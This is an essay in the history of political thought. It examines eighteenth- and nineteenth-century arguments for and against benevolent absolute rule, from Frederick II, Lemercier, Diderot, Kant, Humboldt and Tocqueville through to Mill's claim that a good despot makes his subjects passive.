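In the eighteenth century, absolute monarchs such as Frederick II of Prussia, Catherine II of Russia and Joseph II of Austria took up ideas from contemporary philosophers, reformed their laws, and said they ruled for their subjects' benefit. Historians call this enlightened despotism or enlightened absolutism, and often sum it up in the maxim "everything for the people, nothing by the people". Some of its critics had first-hand experience of these rulers. Denis Diderot spent a winter talking to Catherine, and Immanuel Kant was Frederick's subject.

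### The first servant of the state

In *Forms of Government and the Duties of Rulers* (1777), Frederick II argued that citizens had raised one man above the rest only because of the services he could do them. The ruler's duty was to uphold the laws, do justice, protect morals and defend the country. A king was therefore "merely the principal servant of the State", and did wrong if he spent taxes on luxury. Frederick thought an ignorant king as guilty as a malicious one, because the people suffer equally from both.

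Frederick's case for monarchy was mainly about coordination. Ministers don't own the state, he argued, so they have no real interest in its welfare, and each undoes his predecessor's work to make a name for himself. Frederick thought that only a king who did the work himself could make all the parts of a government serve a single purpose, as the parts of a watch all serve to measure time. In the 1789 English translation, which McCulloch reproduces in *Frederick II, King of Prussia*, he compares the prince to the head of a body, whose duty is "to see, think, and act for the whole community". Mill later used nearly the same terms to criticize good despotism.

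Frederick did want the king to consider what ordinary people needed. The king should imagine himself a peasant or a manufacturer, use good sense to decide what he would then want from a king, and do it, but nobody would consult actual peasants or manufacturers. Frederick also wanted the king to be as disinterested as if his fellow citizens could call him to account at any moment, although in fact they could not. He held that people who set up a ruler had never given him authority over their beliefs, so the king had no right to interfere with religion, but only the king could enforce this limit.

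Frederick ends the essay by admitting that even a hard-working prince may choose bad officials, receive false reports and never learn of injustices that people hide from him, and that he can't be everywhere in a large kingdom. Here a reigning king makes part of the reliability argument himself. Another difficulty was that he depended on the people who profited from serfdom, though he had the goodwill and the legal authority to end it. He called serfdom the unhappiest of all conditions and said that nobody was born to be the slave of his equal, but he thought that abolishing it suddenly would upset the whole management of estates and oblige the state to compensate the nobility.

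### Legal despotism

A group of French economists, the Physiocrats, made a bolder case for absolute monarchy. They thought that agriculture was the source of all wealth and that trade should be free. As *Physiocrats and Physiocracy* explains, they blamed vested interests for blocking the natural market, and wanted an authority without constitutional checks to override them. Lemercier de la Rivière, in *L'ordre naturel et essentiel des sociétés politiques* (1767), called this authority legal despotism. His argument turns on *évidence*, the certainty of a truth that nobody can doubt after understanding it:

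1. Society has a natural order, founded on property and the liberty to enjoy it, which makes everyone as well off as possible.
2. People can know this order with complete certainty.
3. Nobody deliberates about what is certain. Such knowledge compels the will, as a despot does.
4. Certain truths never conflict, so the authority that rests on them must be undivided, and a single ruler should hold it.

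Lemercier's model of a legal despot was Euclid, who in his view had reigned over all enlightened peoples for centuries without contradiction. A king who knew the natural order would rule in the same way, by announcing laws that God had already made. Lemercier wanted public instruction and freedom to disagree because he was sure the truth would win.

Lemercier contrasted legal despotism with arbitrary despotism, which rests on opinion and force, and which he hated as much as any republican did. He thought arbitrary despotism was bad even for the despot. An arbitrary despot depends on soldiers who can take his power away, so he is like a wicker figure that seems to drive a machine but is moved by it. Emperors in the late Roman Empire were killed by citizens if they robbed them to enrich the army, and by soldiers if they restrained the army. Arbitrary despots also make themselves poor, because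 people stop producing when their property isn't safe. The legal despot owns a share of what the land yields after costs, so he prospers only if the landowners do. Lemercier answered the complaint that despotism had only done harm by saying that society had done great harm too, and that this didn't make society bad in itself.

The theory assumes that a ruler who knows what is right will do it. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, notes that Lemercier blamed arbitrary rule on ignorance rather than a lack of will to govern well. If he was right, educating the king would be enough to prevent arbitrary rule.

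The Marquis de Mirabeau, another Physiocrat, sent the book to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Rousseau replied in July 1767, in *Lettre a Monsieur le Marquis de Mirabeau*, that nothing had seemed less evident to him than the chapter on evidence. He argued that governing requires combining principles, applying them, and making exceptions for times and places, and that the public can never see all of this with certainty. Even if it could, he wrote, people seldom act on what they know, just as a spendthrift knows he is ruining himself and carries on. He concluded that the system would suit the people of Utopia but was worthless for the children of Adam, and that "legal despotism" was two contradictory words.

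Rousseau went on to say that the great problem in politics was to find a form of government that puts the law above man, which he compared to squaring the circle. If no such form exists, as he suspected, he thought we should go to the other extreme, put one man as far above the law as possible, and wish that the despot could be God. Then he remembered Caligula and Nero and groaned at being human. In this letter, at least, he objected to despots because they are human, so his objection would not apply to a perfect one.

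The economist André Morellet, who shared most of the Physiocrats' views on trade and property, attacked the comparison with Euclid in *On relying on the power of evidence to avoid establishing a balance of power* (1767). He observed that nobody gains by denying that a ball fills two-thirds of the cylinder that encloses it, whereas people often have strong reasons to ignore political truths. A despot who once saw what was right may change his mind out of boredom, passion or a mistaken view of his interests. His subjects may still see what is right, but he has kept all the force for himself. Lemercier fell back on passive resistance, citing Chinese soldiers who laid down their arms when the emperor ordered them to sack a city. Morellet replied that the despot would send more obedient soldiers.

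Morellet also made a point that doesn't depend on the despot's mistakes. Suppose the law lets a master kill his slave, but the slave is too useful for that to be in the master's interest. Morellet allowed that this might protect the slave completely, but he argued that the master's power would still be arbitrary because nobody else's will limits it. Only another person able to stop the master could change that. Justice and conscience could not, because they are not people. Richard Price would soon say something similar about kind masters. Morellet's argument explains why a ruler who behaves well can still be a despot, but he didn't explain what is wrong with a despot who is certain to behave well.

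### Diderot on a run of good despots

Diderot, the chief editor of the *Encyclopédie*, was not always hostile to powerful reformers. According to Benoît Malbranque's preface to a recent edition, Diderot marvelled at Lemercier de la Rivière's book when it first appeared. A 2019 New Statesman article says that he never quite trusted tyrants to bring about progress, but believed that he could teach them and that an enlightened legislator could mould a people like clay. In 1773 he went to St Petersburg and told Catherine how Russia might become as advanced as any state in Europe. She answered that philosophers work on paper, while she had to work on human skin.

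But Diderot had already rejected natural rulers in 1751. In an article that appears in Liberty Fund's *Diderot on the nature of political authority (1751)*, he wrote that no man has received from nature the right to command others. He accepted that a father has authority over his children, but said that in a state of nature it would end when they could look after themselves.

Diderot set out his case against the good despot in several works of the 1770s. One was a set of notes refuting the philosopher Helvétius, who had quoted Frederick II as saying that nothing is better than arbitrary government under just, humane and virtuous princes. Diderot was indignant that Helvétius had repeated this maxim, and answered that a man is a despot because of how much authority he claims, not because of whether he uses it kindly or cruelly. He was perhaps unfair to Helvétius, who also argued against the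 idea of an enlightened despot, according to Dictionnaire Montesquieu's *Helvétius, Claude Adrien*.

He then argued that a despot's virtues are the most dangerous thing about him. The danger develops in stages:

- While the prince governs well, his subjects have little reason to oppose him, so they stop deliberating about public affairs and stop objecting.
- They come to love him, and their affection turns into a habit of loving and serving whoever is on the throne.
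- After two or three such reigns, they have forgotten their old privileges and no longer think of the government as their business.
- A wicked or stupid successor then inherits all of the prince's power, along with a people who have lost the habit of refusing.

Diderot wrote that three rulers like Elizabeth I in a row would make the English the lowest slaves in Europe. He used the same example in the papers he wrote for Catherine, where he warned that a good despot gives people ten years of happiness that lead to twenty centuries of misery. He repeated the argument in his anonymous contributions to the *Histoire des deux Indes*, a popular history of European colonial trade published under the Abbé Raynal's name. There he said that one just, firm and enlightened despot is a great evil, a second is a greater one, and a third would be the most terrible scourge that could strike a nation. He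 thought people could escape from a slavery imposed by violence, but not from one into which time and justice had led them.

The three Elizabeths are imaginary, so the example illustrates Diderot's argument but isn't evidence for it. England had only one, and within forty years of her death Parliament was at war with the king. Rome is a better test, because between 96 and 180 it had five emperors in a row with a reputation for ruling well. The last was Marcus Aurelius, whom Frederick II named as the nearest anyone had come to his ideal sovereign. His son Commodus misruled for twelve years until members of his household murdered him, and a few months later the imperial guard auctioned the throne. The Roman public played little part in these events, as Diderot would have predicted. But Romans had lost most of their legal means of resistance long before 96, so the episode can't show that good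 emperors made them passive. Mill's preferred Roman example was an earlier pair, Augustus and Tiberius.

Diderot's argument improves on the usual version of the reliability argument, which treats good reigns as a benefit that bad ones may cancel. The expected harm from bad rulers depends on how likely they are and how much damage they can do before someone stops them. Better selection and education of princes make bad rulers less likely, but if Diderot is right, a long run of good princes increases the damage a bad one can do, because people who no longer expect bad kings are less likely to keep watch. Better selection and education could therefore leave a people in more danger than before.

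But this argument fails if every future ruler is certain to be good, because subjects who have forgotten how to resist will then never need to. Diderot had a different argument for that case. In the *Histoire des deux Indes* he says that a herdsman may drive his animals from a poor pasture to a rich one, but doing the same to a society of human beings is tyranny. If they say they are badly off where they are but want to stay, the ruler may try to persuade them but may not force them. Even the best prince would be a criminal if he did good against the general will, simply because he had exceeded his rights. Diderot called the right to oppose a ruler sacred, even when the opposition is foolish. This is the status argument, though he asserts the right more than he defends it.

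Diderot drew the practical conclusion in his *Observations sur le Nakaz*, which he wrote in 1774 on his way home from Russia. The *Nakaz* was Catherine's statement of principles for a commission that was to draft a new code of laws, and it went through thirty editions in four years. Diderot began by saying that the nation is the only true sovereign and the people are the only true legislator. He said a good code should open with an oath that binds ruler and people to the same laws and lets the people depose a ruler who breaks them. He asked whether Catherine meant to keep her despotism or give it up, and added that if she turned pale as she read this, she had thought herself better than she was. Catherine saw the work only after his death and called it babble.

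Diderot was asking a good despot to use her power to make herself removable. A ruler who cared about her people's welfare and accepted his account of what good despots do to their subjects would have a strong reason to agree.

### Kant on fathers, philosophers and sheep

Kant was more patient with Frederick. In "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784) he praised the king for letting people argue as much as they liked, so long as they obeyed. But after Frederick's death he made three distinct arguments against benevolent absolute rule.

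In "Theory and Practice" (1793), Kant imagines a government that is benevolent towards its people as a father is towards his children. Like minors who can't tell what is good or bad for them, the subjects wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and rely on his kindness to want them to be happy. Kant calls this paternal government the greatest despotism conceivable, because its subjects have no rights at all. He argues instead that nobody may force others to be happy in his way. Each person may seek happiness as he sees fit, provided he leaves others the same freedom.

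Although Kant describes the subjects as passive and childlike, his objection in "Theory and Practice" is about their status, not their capacities. The paternal ruler wrongs competent adults by treating them as children, and he does so from the first day of his reign, before their abilities have had time to decline. Kant makes the argument about capacity in "What Is Enlightenment?", where he says that self-appointed guardians first make the people in their care stupid, like domestic cattle, and then warn them how dangerous it would be to walk alone, though they would learn after a few falls.

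Diderot and Kant both distinguished political authority from a father's, but Kant's distinction is more exact. Parents may decide for a small child because the child can't yet decide, and their authority ends when the child can. A paternal ruler claims the same authority, with no set end, over people who can already decide for themselves. Under Kant's principle, knowing more about the means to happiness gives nobody the right to choose another person's happiness for him, so a defender of such a ruler can't justify his authority by answering that he knows far more than other adults about medicine, trade or war.

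The second argument is Kant's objection to philosopher-kings, that power corrupts judgement. He added it to the second edition of *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he says we should not even wish for kings to become philosophers or philosophers to become kings. This is an unusual reliability argument. Plato's ban on property guarded only against greed, while Kant's worry is that holding power damages the judgement that was supposed to entitle philosophers to rule.

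Kant argued that philosophers should advise rulers rather than rule, because power always corrupts judgement. Rulers would find it humiliating to ask their subjects for instruction, so he jokingly proposed a secret article in his draft peace treaty under which rulers would let philosophers speak freely in public and quietly listen. He trusted philosophers in this role because he thought they were incapable of forming factions. He gave no evidence that power always corrupts judgement, and his argument does not apply to a ruler who is assumed to be immune to that corruption.

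The third argument, from *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), does apply to such a ruler. Kant asks why no monarch has ever dared to announce that his people have no rights against him and owe their happiness entirely to his kindness. He answers that the announcement would make all the subjects rise up, even if they were well fed and protected, like docile sheep under a kind and sensible master, and had nothing to complain of. For Kant, a being with freedom is not satisfied with comforts that someone else provides, and ought to demand a government in which the people make the laws together.

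Kant makes two claims here. He predicts that the subjects would rise up, and he may be wrong, since plenty of monarchs have said something close to what he thought none would dare to say and kept their thrones. He also claims that free beings ought to demand a share in making the laws. Contented subjects don't refute this moral claim, because it is about what they are entitled to, not what they want. Kant puts this right ahead of welfare because people disagree about what happiness consists in, so welfare can't supply a principle that everyone must accept, whereas all of them are free. His argument rests on status alone, because he has already granted that the sheep lack nothing else. Anyone who thinks that only welfare matters will reply that nothing is wrong with the subjects' situation.

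Kant demanded much less in practice than his argument suggests. He allowed subjects no right to resist even a tyrant, and left them only what he called freedom of the pen. He thought a monarch could satisfy justice for the time being by making only laws that a whole people could have agreed to, even if no one asked them. In *Perpetual Peace* he even credits Frederick with at least having said that he was only the highest servant of the state. Kant's monarch was to legislate as if the people had consented, much as Frederick had proposed to act as if he were accountable. Even when the people did make the laws, Kant would have denied women and servants the vote. But he regarded the monarch's conduct as a stage on the way to a republic, so subjects still have a claim to one, however contented they are under a monarch.

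### Humboldt on state care

Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian nobleman who later founded the University of Berlin, put the capacity argument at the centre of his political theory. He wrote *The Limits of State Action* in 1792, in his mid-twenties, partly because Karl von Dalberg, a churchman in line to rule the state of Mainz, urged him to. Dalberg thought a government should actively promote its people's happiness, while Humboldt thought it should only protect them from violence, fraud and foreign enemies.

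Humboldt started from the view that the true end of man is the highest and most harmonious development of his powers into a consistent whole. This requires freedom, and also varied situations, because even a free person develops poorly in monotonous surroundings. He then asked what happens to people when the state looks after their positive welfare, by which he meant things like managing farming and industry, relieving the poor and preventing shortages.

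One result is uniformity, because a state works through general rules and so leads people in very different situations to act in the same way. When people solve their own problems together, they find different solutions and learn from one another. Humboldt said that governments which aim at comfort and calm get them by making people alike, but that human beings need variety and activity.

The other result, Humboldt argued, is a loss of energy. A person who is often directed by others soon willingly gives up his remaining independence. He feels that others have taken over his worries, and that he does enough if he waits for their guidance and follows it. His sense of responsibility weakens too, since he can blame the people who guided him. He also does less for his neighbours, because he assumes that the state will help them as it helps him. He therefore becomes less active even in matters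 the state has not taken over.

Humboldt adds that an action can be worth more to a person who chooses it than to one who is told to do it. What a man does only under instruction never becomes part of him, and he does it with mechanical exactness instead of human energy. If a labourer produces something beautiful in this way, Humboldt says, we may admire what he does but despise what he is. By this standard, a good despot who gets his subjects to do all the right things has still achieved little, because they were supposed to develop by making their own choices.

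Humboldt's argument is weak on evidence, because he reasons from general observations about character and offers hardly any cases. Some kinds of state help plainly increase what people can do. A child who learns to read in a state school, for example, has more choices afterwards. Humboldt's essay also opposed state education, but in 1809 he took charge of it in Prussia and reformed it at every level.

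Humboldt's theory is also a weaker objection to despotism than it looks, because it is directed at paternalism. It would allow a king who kept the peace and otherwise left people alone. Humboldt hadn't shown that people need to take part in government in order to develop, and he needed that claim to object to despotism itself.

### Tocqueville on a people who still vote

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French lawyer and politician, supplied much of that step. He travelled in the United States in 1831 and 1832, and near the end of the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840) he described a kind of oppression he thought democracies had to fear. He said the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" didn't fit it because it was new.

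Tocqueville imagines a crowd of equal and similar people, each absorbed in small pleasures and in family and friends, and hardly aware of anyone else. Above them stands an immense power that acts as their guardian. It is absolute, detailed, regular, far-sighted and mild. It sees to their security, foresees their needs, manages their main affairs and directs their industry. It would resemble a father's authority if it were preparing them for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in childhood permanently. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it covers society with a network of small, complicated rules that even the most original minds can't break through, until the nation is a flock of timid and hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd.

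Tocqueville thought this could develop without a tyrant planning it. In a society of equals, he argued, each person is too weak to do much alone and has no powerful patron or local body to turn to. People who distrust their neighbours as rivals and are busy getting richer will ask the state for help with one thing after another. Each request is reasonable, but it leaves them a little less used to acting together.

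Tocqueville adds that these people may still elect their rulers. They want both to be led and to be free, so they set up a single, all-powerful guardian and elect it. They console themselves for having a guardian by thinking that they chose it. Every few years they briefly leave their dependence to choose their master, then return to it.

Suppose the man in the earlier example, whose guardian chose his flat, his doctor and his job, could hire a new guardian every four years. He would be safer, since he could replace a guardian who stole from him. He would also have some answer to the status argument, because his guardian would no longer have a power that nobody could take away. But he still couldn't compare two rents or say no to an employer, because he would spend one afternoon every four years choosing a guardian and leave everything else to him. Tocqueville likewise argues that using their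 free choice so briefly and seldom will not stop citizens from gradually losing the ability to think, feel and act for themselves.

So elections alone can't solve the problem. A government that really can lose an election isn't a despotism in the sense defined at the beginning, because its citizens have a legal way to remove it, but they may still suffer the loss that the capacity argument attributes to despotism. The subjects of a king who kept war and taxes to himself but left every village to run its own roads, schools and courts might be more capable than the citizens of an elected government that ran all of these from the capital. The capacity argument therefore counts against a good despot only to the extent that he leaves his people without important things to decide, or that deciding them only as long as he allows it is a poor substitute for deciding them by right.

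Tocqueville said that an elected guardian was far better than one who answered to nobody, since citizens who obey it can at least think that they are obeying themselves. But he doubted that elections would stay useful, because people who have given up managing their own affairs will be bad at choosing those who manage them. No one, he wrote, should expect a wise and energetic government to come from the votes of a nation of servants. Like Diderot, he thought that comfortable dependence gradually destroys the safeguard against bad rulers, although the safeguard Diderot had in mind was the people's ability to resist rather than their ability to choose.

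Tocqueville also wanted citizens to practise self-government constantly. He admired New England towns, where residents met to settle local business and filled many small offices, and he said that such institutions are to liberty what primary schools are to knowledge. He valued juries and voluntary associations for similar reasons. He observed that it is hard to interest a man in the fate of the whole state, but if someone proposes to run a road past the end of his land, the man sees at once how public business affects his own. The man starts with the road, finds that he needs his neighbours' help, and gets used to working with them.

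Tocqueville's tutelary power was a forecast, and he knew of no country that fully matched it. He assumed that people who depend on officials in small matters will become passive in large ones. The opposite is conceivable, since someone whom the state has freed from worry about roads and doctors' bills may have more time for politics. Tocqueville would reply that such a person has the time but has never acquired the interest or the skill. Which view is right depends on how people acquire them, and his only evidence was what he had observed in America and France.

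### What Mill took from them

Mill knew the work of both Tocqueville and Humboldt well. He reviewed each volume of *Democracy in America* as it came out and corresponded with Tocqueville. He came to Humboldt's essay later, because it did not appear in full until 1851, sixteen years after Humboldt's death, and an English translation followed in 1854. Mill took the motto of *On Liberty* from the essay, a sentence about the absolute and essential importance of human development in its richest diversity.

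Mill took from Humboldt the idea that developing one's powers is a large part of living well, not just a means to other things. This gave him a reason to count passivity as a loss even among people who were comfortable. He also adopted Humboldt's two conditions for this development, freedom and variety of situations, and complained in *On Liberty* that variety of situations was disappearing in England.

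Humboldt had mostly been thinking of the practice people get in private life and work, but Mill learned from Tocqueville's account of New England that they also get it from public business, and that voting every few years gives them too little. In his *Autobiography*, Mill said that Tocqueville had moved him away from pure democracy and put him on guard against centralisation. But in his 1840 review, he argued that Tocqueville had blamed equality for effects that came from commerce, since the English middle class showed many of them in a very unequal country.

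In *On Liberty*, Mill gave up any appeal to abstract right independent of utility, so he couldn't use Kant's strongest argument, that even well-fed subjects have a claim to make their own laws. To condemn a despot who governed perfectly, Mill had to show that the subjects would be worse off, and he looked for the harm in the kind of people they would become.

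## Mill's argument that a good despot makes people passive

Before attacking the good despot, Mill sets out a standard for judging governments in chapter II of *Considerations on Representative Government*. He argues that good government depends above all on the qualities of the people who live under it. Rules of procedure can't secure justice if witnesses usually lie and judges take bribes, and a wide right to vote does little good if electors choose whichever candidate spends the most. Because he also considers the people's well-being the whole purpose of government, Mill concludes that a government's most important task is to improve their intelligence, their morals and their ability to get things done.

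Mill therefore judges a government by "what it makes of the citizens, and what it does with them". The second part covers its laws, courts, taxes and public offices. He thought the best way to run these would be much the same in a free country and in an absolute monarchy, though a monarchy was less likely to adopt it. So he could grant that a despot might administer perfectly, and thus run public business as well as a free government, while leaving open what the despot makes of his people.

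But the two tests aren't independent. Mill says in the same chapter that just laws, honest courts and fair taxes would by themselves help a people advance quickly. Someone who doesn't have to worry about robbery has more energy for improving his own life and other people's. So a perfect despot must do his subjects some good just by governing them well, and Mill has to show that absolute rule harms them more than good administration helps.

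### The argument in six steps

Mill's argument at the start of chapter III runs as follows:

1. Suppose the despot governs perfectly. This takes an "all-seeing" monarch, and Mill doubts that a good man would accept such exhausting work except to escape intolerable evils and prepare for something better. He puts these doubts aside.
2. Absolute power makes the people passive. They have no say in their common affairs and no prospect of one. Another person's will decides everything, and it is a crime to disobey it.
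3. Thought needs the prospect of a practical effect. Very few people will think hard about public questions, or train for public work, if nothing can come of it.
4. Feeling needs action. Even love within a family depends on people choosing to do things for each other, so a person who has nothing to do for his country won't care about it.
5. The people's intelligence and concern therefore shrink to private life. They attend to their material interests and, once these are secure, to private amusements.
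6. A nation in this condition declines, and a stronger despot or a more energetic people may conquer it.

Mill thought some intelligence would survive under a good despot. Families would still manage their own business, which takes some practical ability. A few scholars would study science, officials would learn the routine maxims of administration, and the despot might organise the country's best minds for war. Religion would survive too, but Mill thought it would come to concern each person's own salvation, and so would do little to make people care about one another.

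Mill uses "passive" in two senses. He writes that passivity is implied in the very idea of absolute power, but this is true only of legal passivity: nothing a despot's subjects think or want has to affect what the government does. Mill concludes that their minds will be passive too, which doesn't follow. A prisoner has no control over when his cell door opens, but he may think about it all day. To show that the subjects' minds will be passive, Mill needs his empirical claims about thought and feeling.

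Both claims are too strong as Mill states them. Football supporters study tactics they can't change and care deeply about clubs in which they have no say. Many Russian peasants fought hard against Napoleon in 1812, though they had no share in the tsar's government. Mill has a reasonable answer about the supporters, because he compares the political knowledge of a despot's subjects to what people know about tools they have never handled. A supporter can demand a new striker without having to find the money or decide which player to sell, so he can be well informed for decades and still be unfit to run a club. This weaker claim is that people may think about public affairs under a despot but won't learn to judge them well. Aristotle's account of practical wisdom implies something close to this.

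The claim about national decline is also empirical, and a good despot could probably avoid the worst of it. Mill grants him military talent, which he could use to keep conquerors out. If he did, Mill would have to fall back on the idea he shared with Humboldt, that developing and using one's powers is a large part of living well. In *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Brink explains that nobody can supply this good to someone else by bypassing that person's agency. A ruler could help his subjects develop their powers, as a coach trains a runner, but he could not use those powers for them. On this view, a despot who makes all the decisions deprives his subjects of part of their welfare even if the nation never declines.

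### The despot who allows a free press

Mill imagines a good despot who hands some decisions back to his people, as a perfect guardian could to the man in his care. This despot allows a free press, leaves local affairs to local people and consults elected councils, but keeps control of taxes and final authority over making and carrying out laws. Mill agrees that this would remove a considerable part of the harm, because the despot would no longer stop people from becoming politically active and competent.

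It would also put the despot in a difficult position. Suppose he wants to flood a valley to make a reservoir, and most of the people oppose it. If he gives way, Mill says, he is no longer a despot but a constitutional king, in effect a first minister whom the people can't dismiss. If he bans the protests, he is an ordinary despot again. If he builds the reservoir and lets the protests go on, he starts a lasting conflict with his people, which Mill thinks he must eventually lose.

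Mill's prediction about the last case is the weakest part of the dilemma. It fits a ruler who often overrides his people and is sometimes wrong. A ruler who overrode them once in ten years, explained himself fully and always turned out to be right might keep their support. Mill could answer that after seeing him proved right for thirty years, people would stop arguing with him. Public opinion would then repeat the government's views, and the free press would no longer give people much practice in judging.

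Whether a ruler who always gives way is still a despot also depends partly on the definition. If a despot is someone whose power the ruled cannot legally check or remove, this ruler is still one, because he could stop giving way at any time. Mill saw that this mattered, and said that the citizens, however much liberty they enjoyed in practice, could never forget that they had it only because the ruler allowed it. But that is mainly an objection to their status, since citizens who run their towns, argue in their newspapers and usually get their way are using the capacities that Mill said a despot's subjects would lose.

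Mill needs some reason to think that people learn less from decisions that someone else can cancel. Later in the chapter, he says that having to plead "from outside the door" with those who decide their fate discourages people, and that they become more self-reliant when their success doesn't depend on the impression they make on a body they don't belong to. This suggests that a town council under the lenient despot would spend part of its time working out what he would tolerate. Its members would become good at petitioning, which is a different skill from governing. This is plausible, but the effect would be small if the despot rarely intervened.

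### Education and the strong hand

A despot may also educate his people, and Mill says that doing this properly would be the best excuse for his despotism. But he thinks that any education which makes people more than machines eventually leads them to claim control of their own actions. His example is the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, who had Jesuit teachers. He says that even a Jesuit education was real enough to give them an appetite for freedom.

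Diderot went to a Jesuit school and spent his life under an absolute monarchy, yet he was one of the most active minds in Europe. His example makes it harder for Mill to claim that passivity is an inherent necessity of despotic government. Mill's claim is consistent with it only if he means that a despotism can't educate its people and also last. A despot who really develops his subjects' minds will sooner or later face a demand for self-government, so he has to keep them passive if he wants to keep his power.

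Whether educated people always make this demand is an empirical question, and one generation of French writers can't settle it. But if Mill is right that they do, a despot who is good by Mill's standard will prepare his people for a government without him. Diderot had asked Catherine II for much the same thing.

Mill understood why people wanted a strong ruler, because he had once felt the attraction himself. Brady (1977), in *Mill on Politics & Society*, quotes a letter that Mill wrote in 1831, at twenty-five. In it he described with sympathy the view that it is good for people to submit body and mind to a higher intelligence and virtue, and wrote that the opposite, liberal view showed a thorough ignorance of human nature. Thirty years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he said he wasn't surprised that reformers facing ignorance, indifference and selfish interests sometimes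 longed for "a strong hand" to force improvements through. He thought they forgot that the main part of good government is improving the people themselves. In a free country, a reformer has to change people's minds, so a slow reform may do more good than the same reform by decree.

### Why a good despot may be worse than a bad one

Mill ends his attack by arguing that, in any fairly advanced country, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one because it weakens people's thoughts, feelings and energies more. His example is Rome, where Augustus, the first emperor, ruled mildly for more than forty years. Mill says that this "mild slavery" prepared the Romans for Augustus's successor, Tiberius, and that without it they would probably have had enough spirit to rebel against him.

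Mill also argues, later in the chapter, that a bad despot may leave people alone once he has his own pleasures, but a good one insists on doing them good by making them run their affairs in better ways than they know. His example is Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, whose regulations tied the main French manufactures to fixed processes. This is a fair warning about energetic rulers, but a good despot could avoid the fault by regulating less.

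In *J. S. Mill's Political Thought* (2007), which she edited with Alex Zakaras, Nadia Urbinati also distinguishes tyranny, which stops people from doing what they want and leaves them longing to rebel, from despotism, which changes what they want until they see the despot as a protector. She takes this mainly from Mill's later book *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where he says that men want women's affection as well as their obedience and bring them up to give it. Mill's definition of a good despotism, in which people's minds are formed to consent to their own inactivity, contains the same idea.

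The Roman example doesn't prove much. Augustus came to power after decades of civil war, and the historian Tacitus wrote that the boldest men had died in battle or in political purges. An exhausted people with few leaders might have accepted Tiberius even if Augustus had been harsh. Tiberius also controlled the armies and the imperial guard. In 41, four years after Tiberius died, officers of the guard killed his successor, Caligula, and senators discussed restoring the republic until the guard chose another emperor. So some of the old spirit had survived, but the senators could do little against soldiers.

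Mild rule may weaken resistance without being worse than cruel rule. Mill needs to weigh the suffering of a cruel ruler's victims against the gradual loss of energy among everyone else under a mild one. Fear can make people passive too, as Montesquieu thought. Mill's comparison is most convincing when a bad ruler is likely to follow the good one, and in that form it closely resembles Diderot's argument about a run of good despots.

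Mill made an exception for temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency. Free nations had sometimes chosen to give one man absolute power to end evils that gentler means couldn't. Mill thought this excusable only if the dictator used all his power to remove whatever kept the nation from being free. His examples were Solon, who reformed the laws of Athens in the early sixth century BC and then went abroad, and Pittacus, who ruled Mytilene for ten years and then stepped down. Mill's exceptions for colonies and for less educated voters raise harder questions, because there the people in charge also judge when their power should end.

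### Active and passive characters

Mill had two arguments for representative government. One is about character, and the other is that people's interests are safe only if they can stand up for them. Mill thought the members of Parliament in his day sincerely wanted to help the working classes, but that hardly any of them looked at a question, such as whether workers should strike, as a working man would. This is a good argument against real rulers, whose knowledge is limited. It has less force against a despot who is assumed to see everything, and Mill's case against that ruler rests on character.

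Mill describes two types of character. Active people struggle against evils and try to change their circumstances, while passive people put up with them. He noted that moralists usually praise the passive type, and that most of us prefer it in our neighbours because a contented person is no threat. He gave several reasons for preferring the active type:

- Discontented people are responsible for all improvement in human life.
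- Serious thinking needs the test of practice, and passive people don't apply their ideas to anything.
- Passive people often want what others have but make no effort to get it, so they become envious. Active people are more likely to wish each other well.
- An active person can learn patience more easily than a passive one can learn energy. By testing himself against difficulties, he finds out which ones he can't overcome and which aren't worth the trouble.

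Mill's argument about envy denies that passive people are at least harmless, but he supported it with crude, prejudiced generalisations about envious "Orientals" and southern Europeans rather than evidence. He admitted that some people are truly content, but said that we admire them only if they are still trying to become better people or to help others. He gives no argument here against admiring a fisherman who is content with a small boat and has no ambitions.

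Mill then says that rule by one person or a few undoubtedly encourages the passive type. Rulers who answer to nobody need quiet subjects. Even a ruler who doesn't try to repress his subjects' energy discourages it by his position, because people are less likely to make an effort when they are certain it will fail than when they merely face opposition. This claim is about public affairs, and Mill moves from it too quickly to character in general. A merchant under a despot may be certain that he can't change the law and still work day and night to outsell his rivals.

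### Juries, parishes and the Athenian assembly

The more practical part of Mill's argument is about what people learn from public duties. He says that most people's work is a routine done to satisfy daily wants, which never leads them to think about anyone beyond themselves and their families. Public duties can partly make up for this. Mill believed that sitting in the popular law courts and the assembly had raised the average Athenian citizen to a higher intellectual standard than any other mass of people, ancient or modern. He thought that Englishmen of the lower middle class got a smaller benefit of the same kind from serving on juries and in parish offices, which set them apart from people who had only ever copied documents or sold goods over a counter.

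Mill thought the moral lessons were more valuable still. A juror has to weigh interests that aren't his own and follow a rule other than his own preferences. He usually works beside people with more experience of this, who give him reasons and encourage him to care about the general good. He comes to feel that he is one of the public. A person who never works with others toward a common goal sees his neighbour only as a rival, so Mill expected private morality to suffer too.

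Mill cited the high quality of the speeches that Athenian orators addressed to ordinary citizens. These speeches suggest that the audience could follow a complicated argument, but they are the work of the best speakers, and an Athenian jury also condemned Socrates. Athens was unusual in many other ways, such as its trade and wealth, so it is hard to know how much the assembly contributed to Athenians' abilities. The English case has a similar problem, because men who qualified for juries and parish offices owned more property than those who didn't, and probably had more schooling.

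Zakaras points out that Mill was less hopeful about public life in *On Liberty*, where he said that free discussion often makes people more sectarian and described public opinion as a force that crushes independent minds. Zakaras thinks that giving people a public duty isn't enough to make them public-spirited, since they may use it to help themselves or their group. He separates this moral improvement from more modest effects, such as becoming better informed and feeling some control over one's life. Mill's case against the despot doesn't depend on all of these effects. If serving on a parish council taught a man how to run a meeting and read a budget but left him as selfish as before, a despot who abolished the council would still take away his chance to learn these skills.

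### Choosing for oneself

Mill had already argued in *On Liberty* that people develop their minds only by using them, much as they develop their muscles. In chapter III he says that people exercise perception, judgement, mental activity and even moral preference only when they make a choice. Someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" ability to imitate, while someone who chooses it himself has to observe, predict the results of different options, collect information, decide, and have the self-control to keep to his decision.

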